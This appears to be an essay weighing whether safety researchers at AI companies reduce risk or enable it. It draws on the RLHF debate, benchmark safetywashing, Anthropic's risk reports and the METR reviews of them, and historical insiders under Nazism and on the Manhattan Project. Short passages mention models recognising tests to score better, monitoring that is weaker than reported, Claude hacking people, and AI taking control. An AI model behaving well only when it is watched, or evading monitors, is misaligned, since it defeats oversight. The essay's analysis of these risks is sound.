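Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that RLHF had improved the underlying model only modestly. He thought ChatGPT took off because ordinary people could easily talk to it and hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected they would have found out soon anyway, probably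 when GPT-4 came out.

The two then tried to estimate the damage. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that the increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly into building general AI. That would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own part in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

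Soon afterwards, in early 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was aggressive towards its users. Habryka, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, concluded that the next best method didn't produce something a company could sell. This evidence is weak because it comes from one product with an undisclosed training method, but it does count against Christiano's claim that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well as RLHF.

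Christiano also argued that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter objected that the safety benefits would then have arrived anyway too. Christiano answered that most of science consists of doing things sooner or differently, and that this matters a lot. He is right, but the same applies to the harm. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they can take credit for an extra year of experience with alignment, but they are also responsible for the profits arriving a year earlier.

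Christiano had another reason to discount the harm. He thinks that if researchers hold AI back by keeping it less useful, people will underestimate it for longer and progress will be more abrupt when they catch on. He also expects most effective safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous, so a delay long before then would help little. This argument depends on a forecast that nobody could check in 2023, and it would also excuse a lot of capability research. Still, neither man thought the speed-up was zero or as long as years. Speeding AI up by a few days or weeks would be worth it for real progress on alignment, but not for a more polite chatbot. Christiano said that work on RLHF isn't automatically alignment work, and that researchers should have to show which important failure it addresses.

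### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A company can also present ordinary progress as safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easily this could happen. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using principal component analysis, they combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

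A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
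| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |

A company could train a bigger model, do no safety work, and accurately announce that its scores for truthfulness and ethics had gone up. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had cited one version of a bias test as a measure of safety, although scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities and the test's creators had included that version only for comparison.

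An insider who spends a year raising a model's TruthfulQA score may therefore spend most of that time improving its capability. The correlations don't prove this, because they compare different models, and a safety researcher usually tries to improve one. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its results. It has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it may still pick out a real improvement when someone compares two methods on the same model. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, either. The negative correlations are probably the most useful to someone choosing what to work on. For example, more capable models were more sycophantic, so nobody could expect sycophancy to go away by itself.

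The models in the study are now very old, and people who measure safety have found other problems. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, speakers described tests that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the experts who grade them. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this weakness of fixed tests. The company also monitors models in use and has auditors try to expose bad behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get a better safety score just by becoming better at recognising tests.

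### The reassurance of respectable colleagues

Most people can't inspect an AI model, so they judge a company partly by who works there. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and market to consumers. Dominique Martin similarly worried that MSF's presence helped the killers in the Rwandan camps.

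Ellen also blamed 80,000 Hours for lending its good reputation to the companies. The 80,000 Hours job board described jobs at AI companies, including IT support and product engineering, as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one job that Ellen had complained about, but replied that working at these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers.

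Nobody in this debate has measured how many people the safety teams reassure. There are individual cases, such as Carlsmith, whose argument for joining Anthropic relied on his good opinion of Hubinger and Perez. The effect of reputation on legislators is harder to judge. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that he found hard to reconcile with its image (reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz 2026). One was a draft bill for Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Another was a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people came from a "misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Such a letter presumably carries more weight when it comes from a company known for its safety researchers.

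Amodei conceded that the company could have handled both matters better. But he pointed to decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as supporting a Californian AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, aggressively blocking biological misuse, and delaying a model called Mythos. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows what is possible and raises the standard for everyone else.

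This is a fair reply to the charge that the reputation is only for show. But Amodei added that the strategy works far better if the careful company is at the frontier. Staying at the frontier then becomes a safety measure itself, and it seems this argument could be used to justify almost any new model.

A good reputation can also make a warning more credible. One defender of insiders, replying to Holly Elmore's *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, thought a Google DeepMind paper on safety had influenced public discussion much more than it would have coming from an unknown group. So whether a safety team's reputation helps or hurts depends a good deal on what its members say in public.

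### Reports that let the company proceed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for managing the risks of its models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the policy might later impose. They concluded that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not quite negligible. Hubinger was one of the internal reviewers.

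Anthropic's risk reporting had grown to 186 pages by August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe misalignment the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. The company couldn't make this argument without its safety staff, who run the tests, build the monitoring, and supply the evidence executives can use to decide to continue.

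Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

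This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. The company asked for no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

To see why it matters what makes the risk low, suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and 2% with them, and the company won't release anything above 3%. Without the safety team's work, the company doesn't release the model, and nobody faces the risk. With that work, the company releases the model, and everyone faces a 2% risk. The safety work has made the world more dangerous, even though the safeguards work as the team says.

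If the company would have released the model anyway, the same work halves the risk from 4% to 2%. Leaving aside what rivals do, the work is worth doing only if the chance that the company would have released the model without it is above 50%. If the safeguards are worse than the team believes and the real risk is 3%, that chance has to be above 75%.

METR's review suggests that the July models weren't in this position, because their risk would have been low even with poor safeguards. The problem will come with models dangerous enough for the safeguards to matter, and by then people may be used to long reports that conclude the risk is low.

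Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because it had been relying on a safeguard that was partly missing.

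The best reply is that outsiders know about these failings because Anthropic wrote the reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to problems including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. The reports also give reviewers claims to dispute. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. A company with no safety staff would have published no such reports and might still have built the same models.

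The value of outside review depends on what the reviewers can see and do. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, but it can remove confidential details. METR (2026) states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has social ties to the companies, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. If Gyges is right, a favourable review could become another form of permission for a dangerous project to go ahead.

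### Would the world be safer without this work?

Ellen thinks it can. His most basic reason is that engineers are making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world faster than safety researchers can find general methods for containing them. If that is true, safety work has no benefit that could justify even a little help to the project. Christiano agrees with the logic. He wrote that if his whole approach to alignment couldn't work, that would be a powerful argument against RLHF, since most of the benefits wouldn't be real. But he thinks it may well work. In his view, the known arguments that AI will learn to deceive its trainers make deception plausible, perhaps 50% likely, but don't justify 90% confidence.

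Elmore objects for a different reason, because she expects that if all the safety-minded staff left, almost nothing would change inside the companies, but the movement outside would become clearer and more effective. This seems to undermine Ellen's objection, since people whose departure changes nothing can't be enabling very much. One commenter asked why the companies pay safety staff so well if they don't help. Another suggested that they might help to build a lucrative product without having any influence over whether the company builds it, in which case both critics would be right.

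The defenders mostly think this underrates the research. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a company's safety team, argues that much of the world's best experimental safety work happens at these companies. Staff can study models that nobody outside has seen, and their findings can affect real systems much more directly. The post also admits that managers may move people to less useful projects, and that this can be hard to notice. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini models, but couldn't confirm it.

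A commenter on that post pointed out that much of this research has the same drawbacks when people do it at a university or a charity instead. OpenAI could have used RLHF just as profitably if an academic had published it. Researchers who resign can withdraw their name and signature from a company, but it can still use the methods they have already published.

### Work that could stop a model

Some safety work cannot produce a result that would lead a company to cancel a project. If a researcher tries to make a model more honest and succeeds, the company has a better product, and if the attempt fails, the company can release the model as it is. A test of whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, however, can produce a result bad enough to justify stopping. Monitoring improves the product if engineers simply fix each problem it catches, but it could also stop the project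 if the company had agreed to halt training after a certain kind of incident.

Bad safety results also have to have consequences. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Under the old commitment, a safety researcher who reported "we can't tell whether this is safe" could have triggered a pause, whereas now the researcher could only use that finding to argue for one.

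A threshold is also a weak restraint on a project if the company can change it, or if careful people can't agree whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

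Safety work that can improve a model but can't stop its release is still valuable if the company would have released the model anyway. But someone who does only that kind of work can't justify staying by saying they will be able to stop the company if the next model is too dangerous.

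## What did officials and scientists who stayed achieve in the past?

An insider who can't stop a project may still hope to make it less harmful. After 1945, many German officials said this was why they had kept their jobs under Hitler. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, a German Jew who fled the country in 1933, thought they were deceiving either themselves or everyone else, and explained why in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964).

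### Arendt's case against staying

Arendt had expected brutality from Nazi thugs, but her friends' behavior shocked her. Although they had done nothing to bring Hitler to power, they changed their opinions almost overnight once he had it, and stayed in their posts while the Nazis took over one institution after another.

After the war, people who had stayed in their posts under the Nazis said they had wanted to prevent worse, while those who withdrew into private life had cared only about their own "precious souls". Arendt thought this argument might have made sense if they had tried to overthrow the regime from within in its earliest years. But the people who used it weren't conspirators. Most were civil servants whose expertise the regime needed to survive.

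Arendt also rejected the officials' excuse that they had only obeyed. Children obey, she argued, and a child who refuses to cooperate is helpless. But if officials refuse, it is the leader who is helpless, because nobody can run a state alone. So an adult who "obeys" a government is supporting it, whatever he thinks of it in private. She wanted courts to ask such people "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?"

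Hannah Arendt wrote that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She believed that the Nazis relied on this. They introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and officials accepted each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

Arendt gives two reasons for withdrawing. The first is that the regime would have collapsed if enough people had done so, even without open resistance. This is probably true, but it doesn't help an official decide what to do when all his colleagues are staying. The second reason applies however many others leave. Arendt thought the people who refused to take part had asked themselves whether they could live with themselves if they did. They didn't expect to improve the world, and she considered powerlessness a valid excuse for not trying.

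An official who has some power can't use that excuse. If he leaves for his own peace of mind, people he could have saved by staying suffer for it. Whether anyone in Hitler's government had that much power is a factual question, and Luban tried to answer it by looking closely at two lawyers who stayed.

### Bernhard Lösener and the Nuremberg Laws

Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. Late on 13 September 1935, his boss told him to fly to Nuremberg the next morning. Hitler wanted to announce new racial laws at the party rally there, and nobody had finished writing them. By Lösener's account, a small team wrote four versions in two days, and Hitler chose the mildest. Historians doubt parts of this story, since officials had been planning such laws for some time and nobody has found the four drafts.

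The laws took citizenship away from Jews and banned them from marrying other Germans. Lösener fought over who counted as a Jew. A 1933 law had expelled people from the civil service if they had one Jewish grandparent, and some party radicals now wanted to include anyone with a Jewish great-grandparent. Lösener eventually got a rule that, with some exceptions, counted people as Jews only if they had at least three Jewish grandparents.

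He spent years defending this line. He helped keep some mixed families out of the ghettos and got some Jews with non-Jewish spouses excused from wearing the yellow star. He also said he had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to exempt Jews in mixed marriages from deportation to the death camps. He claimed to have spared 100,000 people of mixed descent from the laws and saved 20,000 lives through the exemption for mixed marriages.

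Lösener made serious compromises to stay. He wrote an official commentary on the laws, though he later said he had thought them an outrage from the start. After the mass murders began, he drafted a letter for his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, proposing that the state sterilise everyone with two Jewish grandparents. He said the alternative was death, and that he and Stuckart had first made sure sterilisation on such a scale was technically impossible.

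Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that German Jews deported to Riga had been murdered there, and he asked for a transfer. He continued in his old job until he got a new one fifteen months later. In 1944 he hid a couple who were on the run after the attempt on Hitler's life, and the Gestapo imprisoned him for it.

### How many people did Lösener save?

Luban accepts most of this but doubts the totals. Lösener worked from census figures and racial registers, which count people who had protected status on paper, but that status didn't guarantee safety. Only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them by hiding. Himmler may also have had his own reasons for sparing mixed marriages, or people other than Lösener may have persuaded him.

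Luban also asks what Lösener could have known at the time. If Germany had won the war, or fought longer, the regime would almost certainly have targeted the people he had protected. By Lösener's own account, the SS ignored everything his ministry recommended, so it isn't clear why he expected his exemptions to last.

Lösener was sure that a party zealot would have replaced him, but Stuckart, who was more or less on his side, would have picked the replacement. Stuckart even complained that Lösener's fixation on the Nuremberg Laws had kept them from achieving more. Lösener held his job for ten years but fought over definitions only intermittently. He doesn't say what he did the rest of the time, but a specialist on Jews in that ministry probably did harm.

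After these deductions, Luban still thinks that Lösener saved "a great many people, maybe thousands". That is far fewer than Lösener claimed, though he wasn't obviously lying. He had counted everyone his exemptions covered and assumed that none would have survived without him. An AI safety researcher who counts every dangerous answer a filter blocked as a harm prevented is making the same mistake.

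### Helmuth James von Moltke and the laws of war

Moltke came from Germany's most famous military family and had qualified as a barrister in London. He opposed the Nazis from the beginning and thought about emigrating. Instead, in 1939, he joined the Abwehr, the German high command's intelligence service, as an adviser on international law. There he mostly tried to make the army obey that law.

Moltke lost the argument at most of the meetings he described in his letters to his wife, Freya. In November 1939 he opposed a measure on economic warfare against 25 colleagues, who had an order from Hitler on their side. He went to his chief the next morning, got his backing, and won two days later. In March 1940 he lost another vote, which probably concerned the shooting of French prisoners. He then used his right as an official to record his dissent. This brought the matter to an admiral, who agreed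 with him within five minutes. The next day an order arrived from Hitler that adopted Moltke's conclusion and arguments.

Moltke's other victories were smaller or didn't last. In early November 1941 he held out against 24 men over a decree to strip German Jews abroad, including those the regime had deported, of their citizenship. He told his wife, Freya, that he had halted it "for the moment", but the decree came out on 25 November. In 1942 he fought Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos and shamed his immediate superior into signing an objection, but the order stood. In 1943 he delayed the conscription of Dutch, French and Belgian workers by ten days, and was pleased to have given several hundred thousand people ten more days of normal life.

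Moltke also ran a secret group that planned for a democratic Germany after the war. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944 for warning someone about an informer, later discovered the group, and had him executed a year after his arrest.

Moltke had much more freedom to change what his organisation did than nearly any other German official. His family name protected him, and his chief, Admiral Canaris, secretly opposed Hitler. But Luban argues that Moltke also created some of this freedom himself. Moltke wrote that when one person takes a stand, a surprising number of others will too, but somebody has to go first. Lösener, by contrast, never used moral arguments in meetings because he thought they would ruin him.

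Moltke never felt that his victories settled whether he was guilty. In October 1941, after the round-ups of Berlin's Jews had begun, he asked Freya how anyone could know of such things and sit in a heated flat drinking tea.

### Was Arendt wrong?

Luban was inclined to agree with Arendt when he began his study, but he concluded that she "got it quite wrong". Both men did things by staying that they couldn't have done if they had resigned, and Luban finds no sign that either resignation would have inspired others. Her advice would have worked if everyone had followed it, but very few people were going to. He adds that staying is defensible only for people who actively resist and have enough allies to achieve something, and that Arendt is right when those allies are missing.

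Luban's two counterexamples seem enough to refute Arendt's sweeping claim. But he also says that neither man's judgement decayed in the way she predicted, which is hard to accept in Lösener's case. In 1935 Lösener was arguing about which families should keep their citizenship. Within seven years he was drafting a proposal to sterilise them and thinking of it as a rescue. He may have been right that nothing better was available, but this is still what Arendt meant by a series of lesser evils.

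Luban's other inference, that if officials had room for manoeuvre in the Third Reich they have more elsewhere, is also shaky. He mentions an American government tax lawyer who objected when the Reagan administration wanted to let religious universities that discriminated by race keep their tax exemptions. Her superiors fired her immediately. She had less room than Moltke, though she worked for a far better government, because an official's freedom depends on the office as well as the regime. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, suggests that Arendt may have reached such a severe conclusion because Nazi Germany was so extreme, which is a different reason for caution.

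### What the two biographies leave out

Leora Bilsky and Natalie Davidson, who teach law at Tel Aviv University, object in *Response* (2021) that Luban adds up what each man did in his post but misses what both did for the regime as a whole. They point out that dictatorships need law because it reassures the public and foreign investors and helps a government control its own officials. A lawyer who makes a persecution more orderly may therefore save some of its victims while also strengthening the persecutors.

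Lösener's narrower definition of who counted as Jewish may have made the Nuremberg Laws easier for Germans to accept. A broader one would have affected many more families and might have provoked real opposition. Lösener himself had warned the drafters in Nuremberg that if the definition was too broad, every German family with a Jewish relative might turn against the regime. He won concessions by persuading the Nazis that moderation was in their interest, and he may have been right about that.

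Moltke's position raises a similar problem, because employing a distinguished lawyer to check compliance with international law makes a military look as if it complies. Luban himself supplies some evidence that people misread Moltke. Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen, a Bavarian aristocrat who loathed Hitler and died in Dachau, wrote in his diary in July 1944 that Moltke and his kind had provided cover for the regime's crimes for years. If a well-informed enemy of the Nazis took Moltke for a supporter, less hostile Germans presumably did too.

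Georg Konrad Morgen is a more disturbing example than either of Luban's lawyers. As an SS judge, he investigated corruption in the concentration camps. When he discovered the gas chambers, he thought of telling the foreign press, but decided he could do more by staying and prosecuting the men who ran them for theft and unauthorised killings. His plan failed, and he had meanwhile come to regard the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners at Buchenwald as legal. He was free to pursue any crime except the authorised mass murder, and he doesn't seem to have noticed that this made his freedom nearly worthless.

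Bilsky and Davidson contrast him with Ernst Fraenkel, who defended political prisoners as a private lawyer. Fraenkel noticed that the Gestapo might seize clients who were acquitted. He therefore sometimes preferred to lose, and even advised clients to confess to things they hadn't done, because an ordinary prison was safer than a concentration camp. He later published abroad an analysis of the Nazi legal system. Fraenkel took neither of the options Luban compares, staying in office and going home.

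Their objection is weaker because they mostly put it as questions. Nobody can say how many Germans would have rebelled against a broader law, or whether the Abwehr's legal department fooled anyone who didn't want to be fooled. The persecutors might have lost some legitimacy if Lösener had resigned, but that possibility doesn't show that he should have, given the thousands who survived. Still, he couldn't have known he was right to stay just by counting the people he exempted.

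### The judge whose successor really was worse

Franz Schlegelberger could argue more plausibly than Lösener that he had kept out someone worse. He was the senior civil servant in Germany's Justice Ministry from 1931, ran the ministry from January 1941, and resigned in August 1942. At Nuremberg in 1947, he told American judges that Himmler's police had been trying to take over the courts and that he had stayed because a worse man would have replaced him if he had left.

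The judges of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal agreed with much of this. The police had indeed been attacking the courts. Schlegelberger's successor, Otto Thierack, let the police take over much of the ministry's work, and they murdered "untold thousands" of Jews and political prisoners. Famous Trials' *A Commentary on the Justice Trial* also notes that the brutality increased after Schlegelberger left.

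But the judges convicted Schlegelberger because of what he had done to keep Hitler's favour. According to the judgment, as reprinted on the German history site Lernen aus der Geschichte, he drafted the basis of a special criminal law for Poles and Jews in the occupied East. He signed the decree that assigned the courts to try people seized under the regime's secret "Night and Fog" programme. When Hitler objected to the sentence given to a Jewish man named Luftglas, Schlegelberger ordered Luftglas's death and offered to do the same in other cases if Hitler told him about them.

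The judges thought that he had protected the ministry from the police by having it do the police's work. It was "cold comfort" to the survivors that the police would have killed more people. The judges added that corrupting a court involves an evil that open murder doesn't, because open murderers don't act as judges. According to the transcript held by Harvard Law School, they also found it inconsistent that the defendants claimed to have been holding Himmler back but said they didn't know what sort of forces they were resisting.

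Schlegelberger, too, tried to find a lesser evil for people with two Jewish grandparents. In April 1942 he proposed giving those who could have children a choice between sterilisation and deportation. He cited a letter from the Interior Ministry, quite possibly the one Lösener had drafted. If so, a proposal Lösener meant as a delaying tactic became a serious option in another ministry within weeks.

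The judges didn't convict Schlegelberger merely for staying. A minister who had stayed but refused to sign would have had a much better defence, though Hitler would probably have dismissed him. The judges believed that Schlegelberger had loathed the evil he did but had resigned too late, and they sentenced him to life imprisonment.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the atomic bomb project

The scientists who built the atomic bomb resemble AI researchers more closely than Nazi lawyers do. The scientists worked for an elected government, most admired their colleagues, and many took part only because they feared someone worse would get the bomb first.

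Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, was one of these. He hated the idea of such a weapon, but by November 1939 he was more afraid that Hitler would have one. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he gradually persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using its own. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the American-led Manhattan Project designed the weapon.

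That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat recalls feeling that this aim betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. Towards the end of 1944, it became clear that the Germans had given up on a bomb, which removed his reason for being there, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the peace movement he later helped to found, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

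His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and hardly anyone knew why he had gone. Army intelligence had compiled a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. He showed that it was worthless, but the security chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. His official excuse was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He hadn't in fact heard from her in years, and he later learned that the Nazis had murdered her.

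Rotblat asked other scientists why they hadn't left when the German threat disappeared. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and wanted to put off any debate about using it until after the test. Others put off the debate until after the war, because they thought the bomb would save American lives. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He considered these three groups, the scientists with a social conscience, a minority. The rest were happy to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

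The first two groups kept putting off their objections until there was nothing left to object to. But Rotblat was late too. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* says that Germany had practically abandoned its bomb as early as 1942, more than a year before he arrived at Los Alamos. Scientists inside the project had little way of finding this out, and the people who ran it had no interest in slowing down. AI researchers who stay because they believe a reckless rival is close behind should probably ask how they know that, and who told them.

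### Protest from inside: Franck and Szilard

Other scientists stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. When James Franck, a German Nobel laureate, joined the project's Chicago laboratory in 1942, he obtained a promise that if America got the bomb first, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government.

On 11 June 1945 Franck and six colleagues, including the physicist Leo Szilard, signed the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and set off an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington the next day but couldn't see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and had to leave it with a critical covering note from his own superior, Arthur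 Compton. On 16 June a panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. Seventy people signed the final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first test. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wouldn't let people circulate it there. The signatories sent it through official channels, as the rules required, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Truman was in Germany at the time and almost certainly never read it.

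The protests failed, although the protesters were eminent and right about the arms race. They knew the project's secrets but could reach the decision-makers only through people who disagreed with them. Secrecy rules also kept them from appealing to the public. An employee at an AI company who can write to the chief executive at any time has more access than Szilard did, but a confidentiality agreement can still keep that employee from appealing to anyone else.

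The Chicago scientists had more success after the war. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and joined colleagues from the other laboratories in lobbying Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. In 1946 Congress passed a law that gave control to a civilian commission instead. Legislators listened to these scientists because they had built the bomb. This is probably the best evidence from the episode that people can gain useful influence by staying, but the scientists used that influence only after the project had done what they feared.

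### Hans Bethe returns

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In autumn 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, his colleague Edward Teller asked him to return to work on a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, but Bethe refused. In February 1950, days after Truman announced that the United States would pursue the bomb, Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly urged the government to promise never to use it first.

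The Korean War began in June 1950, and early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a hydrogen bomb design that looked likely to work. Bethe changed his mind and spent several months of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to develop it. That November the first full test released about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

Bethe later said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos. He also said he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

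Hans Bethe became a force for disarmament after working on the hydrogen bomb. In 1958 he chaired a government panel on ending nuclear tests, and he supported the 1963 treaty that banned them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But he may not have needed to work on the hydrogen bomb to do this, because he already had a great reputation from the wartime project. Edward Teller had even more standing on the hydrogen bomb and used it to oppose the same treaty, so working inside the project helped whichever side a scientist supported.

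Rotblat left Los Alamos but ended up working for much the same cause. He moved into medical physics and in 1957 helped to organise the first Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to prevent nuclear war. Some of his old colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos joined him in Pugwash. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Judging from these two lives, whether each man left or stayed seems to have mattered less than what he did over the next forty years.

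### Applying these cases to AI companies

These people are a poor sample for estimating an AI insider's chances. Luban acknowledges that his two lawyers are unrepresentative, since ordinary functionaries don't become notable historical figures. Moltke is famous partly because his wife saved his letters. Supporters of Lösener's former colleague Hans Globke published Lösener's memoir in 1961, when Globke was under attack for his Nazi past and needed a favourable account of their office. If a thousand officials stay to moderate a regime and ten of them save many lives, those ten will get biographies, and anyone who reads all ten will think that staying usually works, although it failed 99% of the time.

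The same bias affects how we see people who left. Rotblat is remembered because he won a Nobel Prize, while the officials who resigned in 1933 and returned to private life have been forgotten. The failures of people like Franck and Szilard may be more informative, because they were able, well-connected insiders who tried hard, and historians know about their efforts even though they failed.

It's also hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Even Schlegelberger's case is unclear. His successor was more brutal, but the whole regime was becoming more murderous in 1942, and Schlegelberger might have gone along with the new policies as he had with the old ones. Comparing the ministry before and after he left therefore exaggerates how much he had restrained it. Similarly, if an AI company became more reckless after its safety lead resigned, the resignation might not be the cause, because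 the company may already have been changing.

The biggest difference from AI safety work is that Lösener and Moltke were dealing with crimes already under way. Moltke could stop an order to shoot prisoners and know that the prisoners were alive the next day. An AI safety researcher, like Williams's chemist George, can't point to anyone the work has saved. If replacement means extinction, the researcher also can't get some people exempted, as Lösener did, because the work either helps to prevent the catastrophe or saves nobody. A gradual loss of human control would leave more to bargain over, such as which decisions people still make.

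Staying at a company that risks a catastrophe is in some ways easier to justify than staying in a regime that has set out to persecute people. Arendt limited most of her argument to totalitarian states, where every public job required accepting the regime's principles. But AI researchers can't plead powerlessness as easily as a German official could, since they can object or resign without fear of the Gestapo.

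The difference between a crime and a risk also affects when an insider would know to leave. Lösener asked for his transfer after he heard about the murders near Riga, and Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no bomb. Both acted late, but they were responding to definite news. A researcher who waits for comparable proof that an AI system can take control from people may get it only when the system does so.

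## What have insiders changed at AI companies?

People at AI companies can protest without risking prison, and they have done so often since 2018. Sometimes the company then did what they wanted, but that alone doesn't show that the protest caused the change. The company may have been responding to its customers or to an accident, or its leaders may have wanted the change anyway.

### Google and Project Maven

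In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. When staff learned of it, about 4,000 signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Several resigned. Google's leaders defended the project at first, but in June 2018 they said they wouldn't renew the contract. They also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That autumn Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because of those principles.

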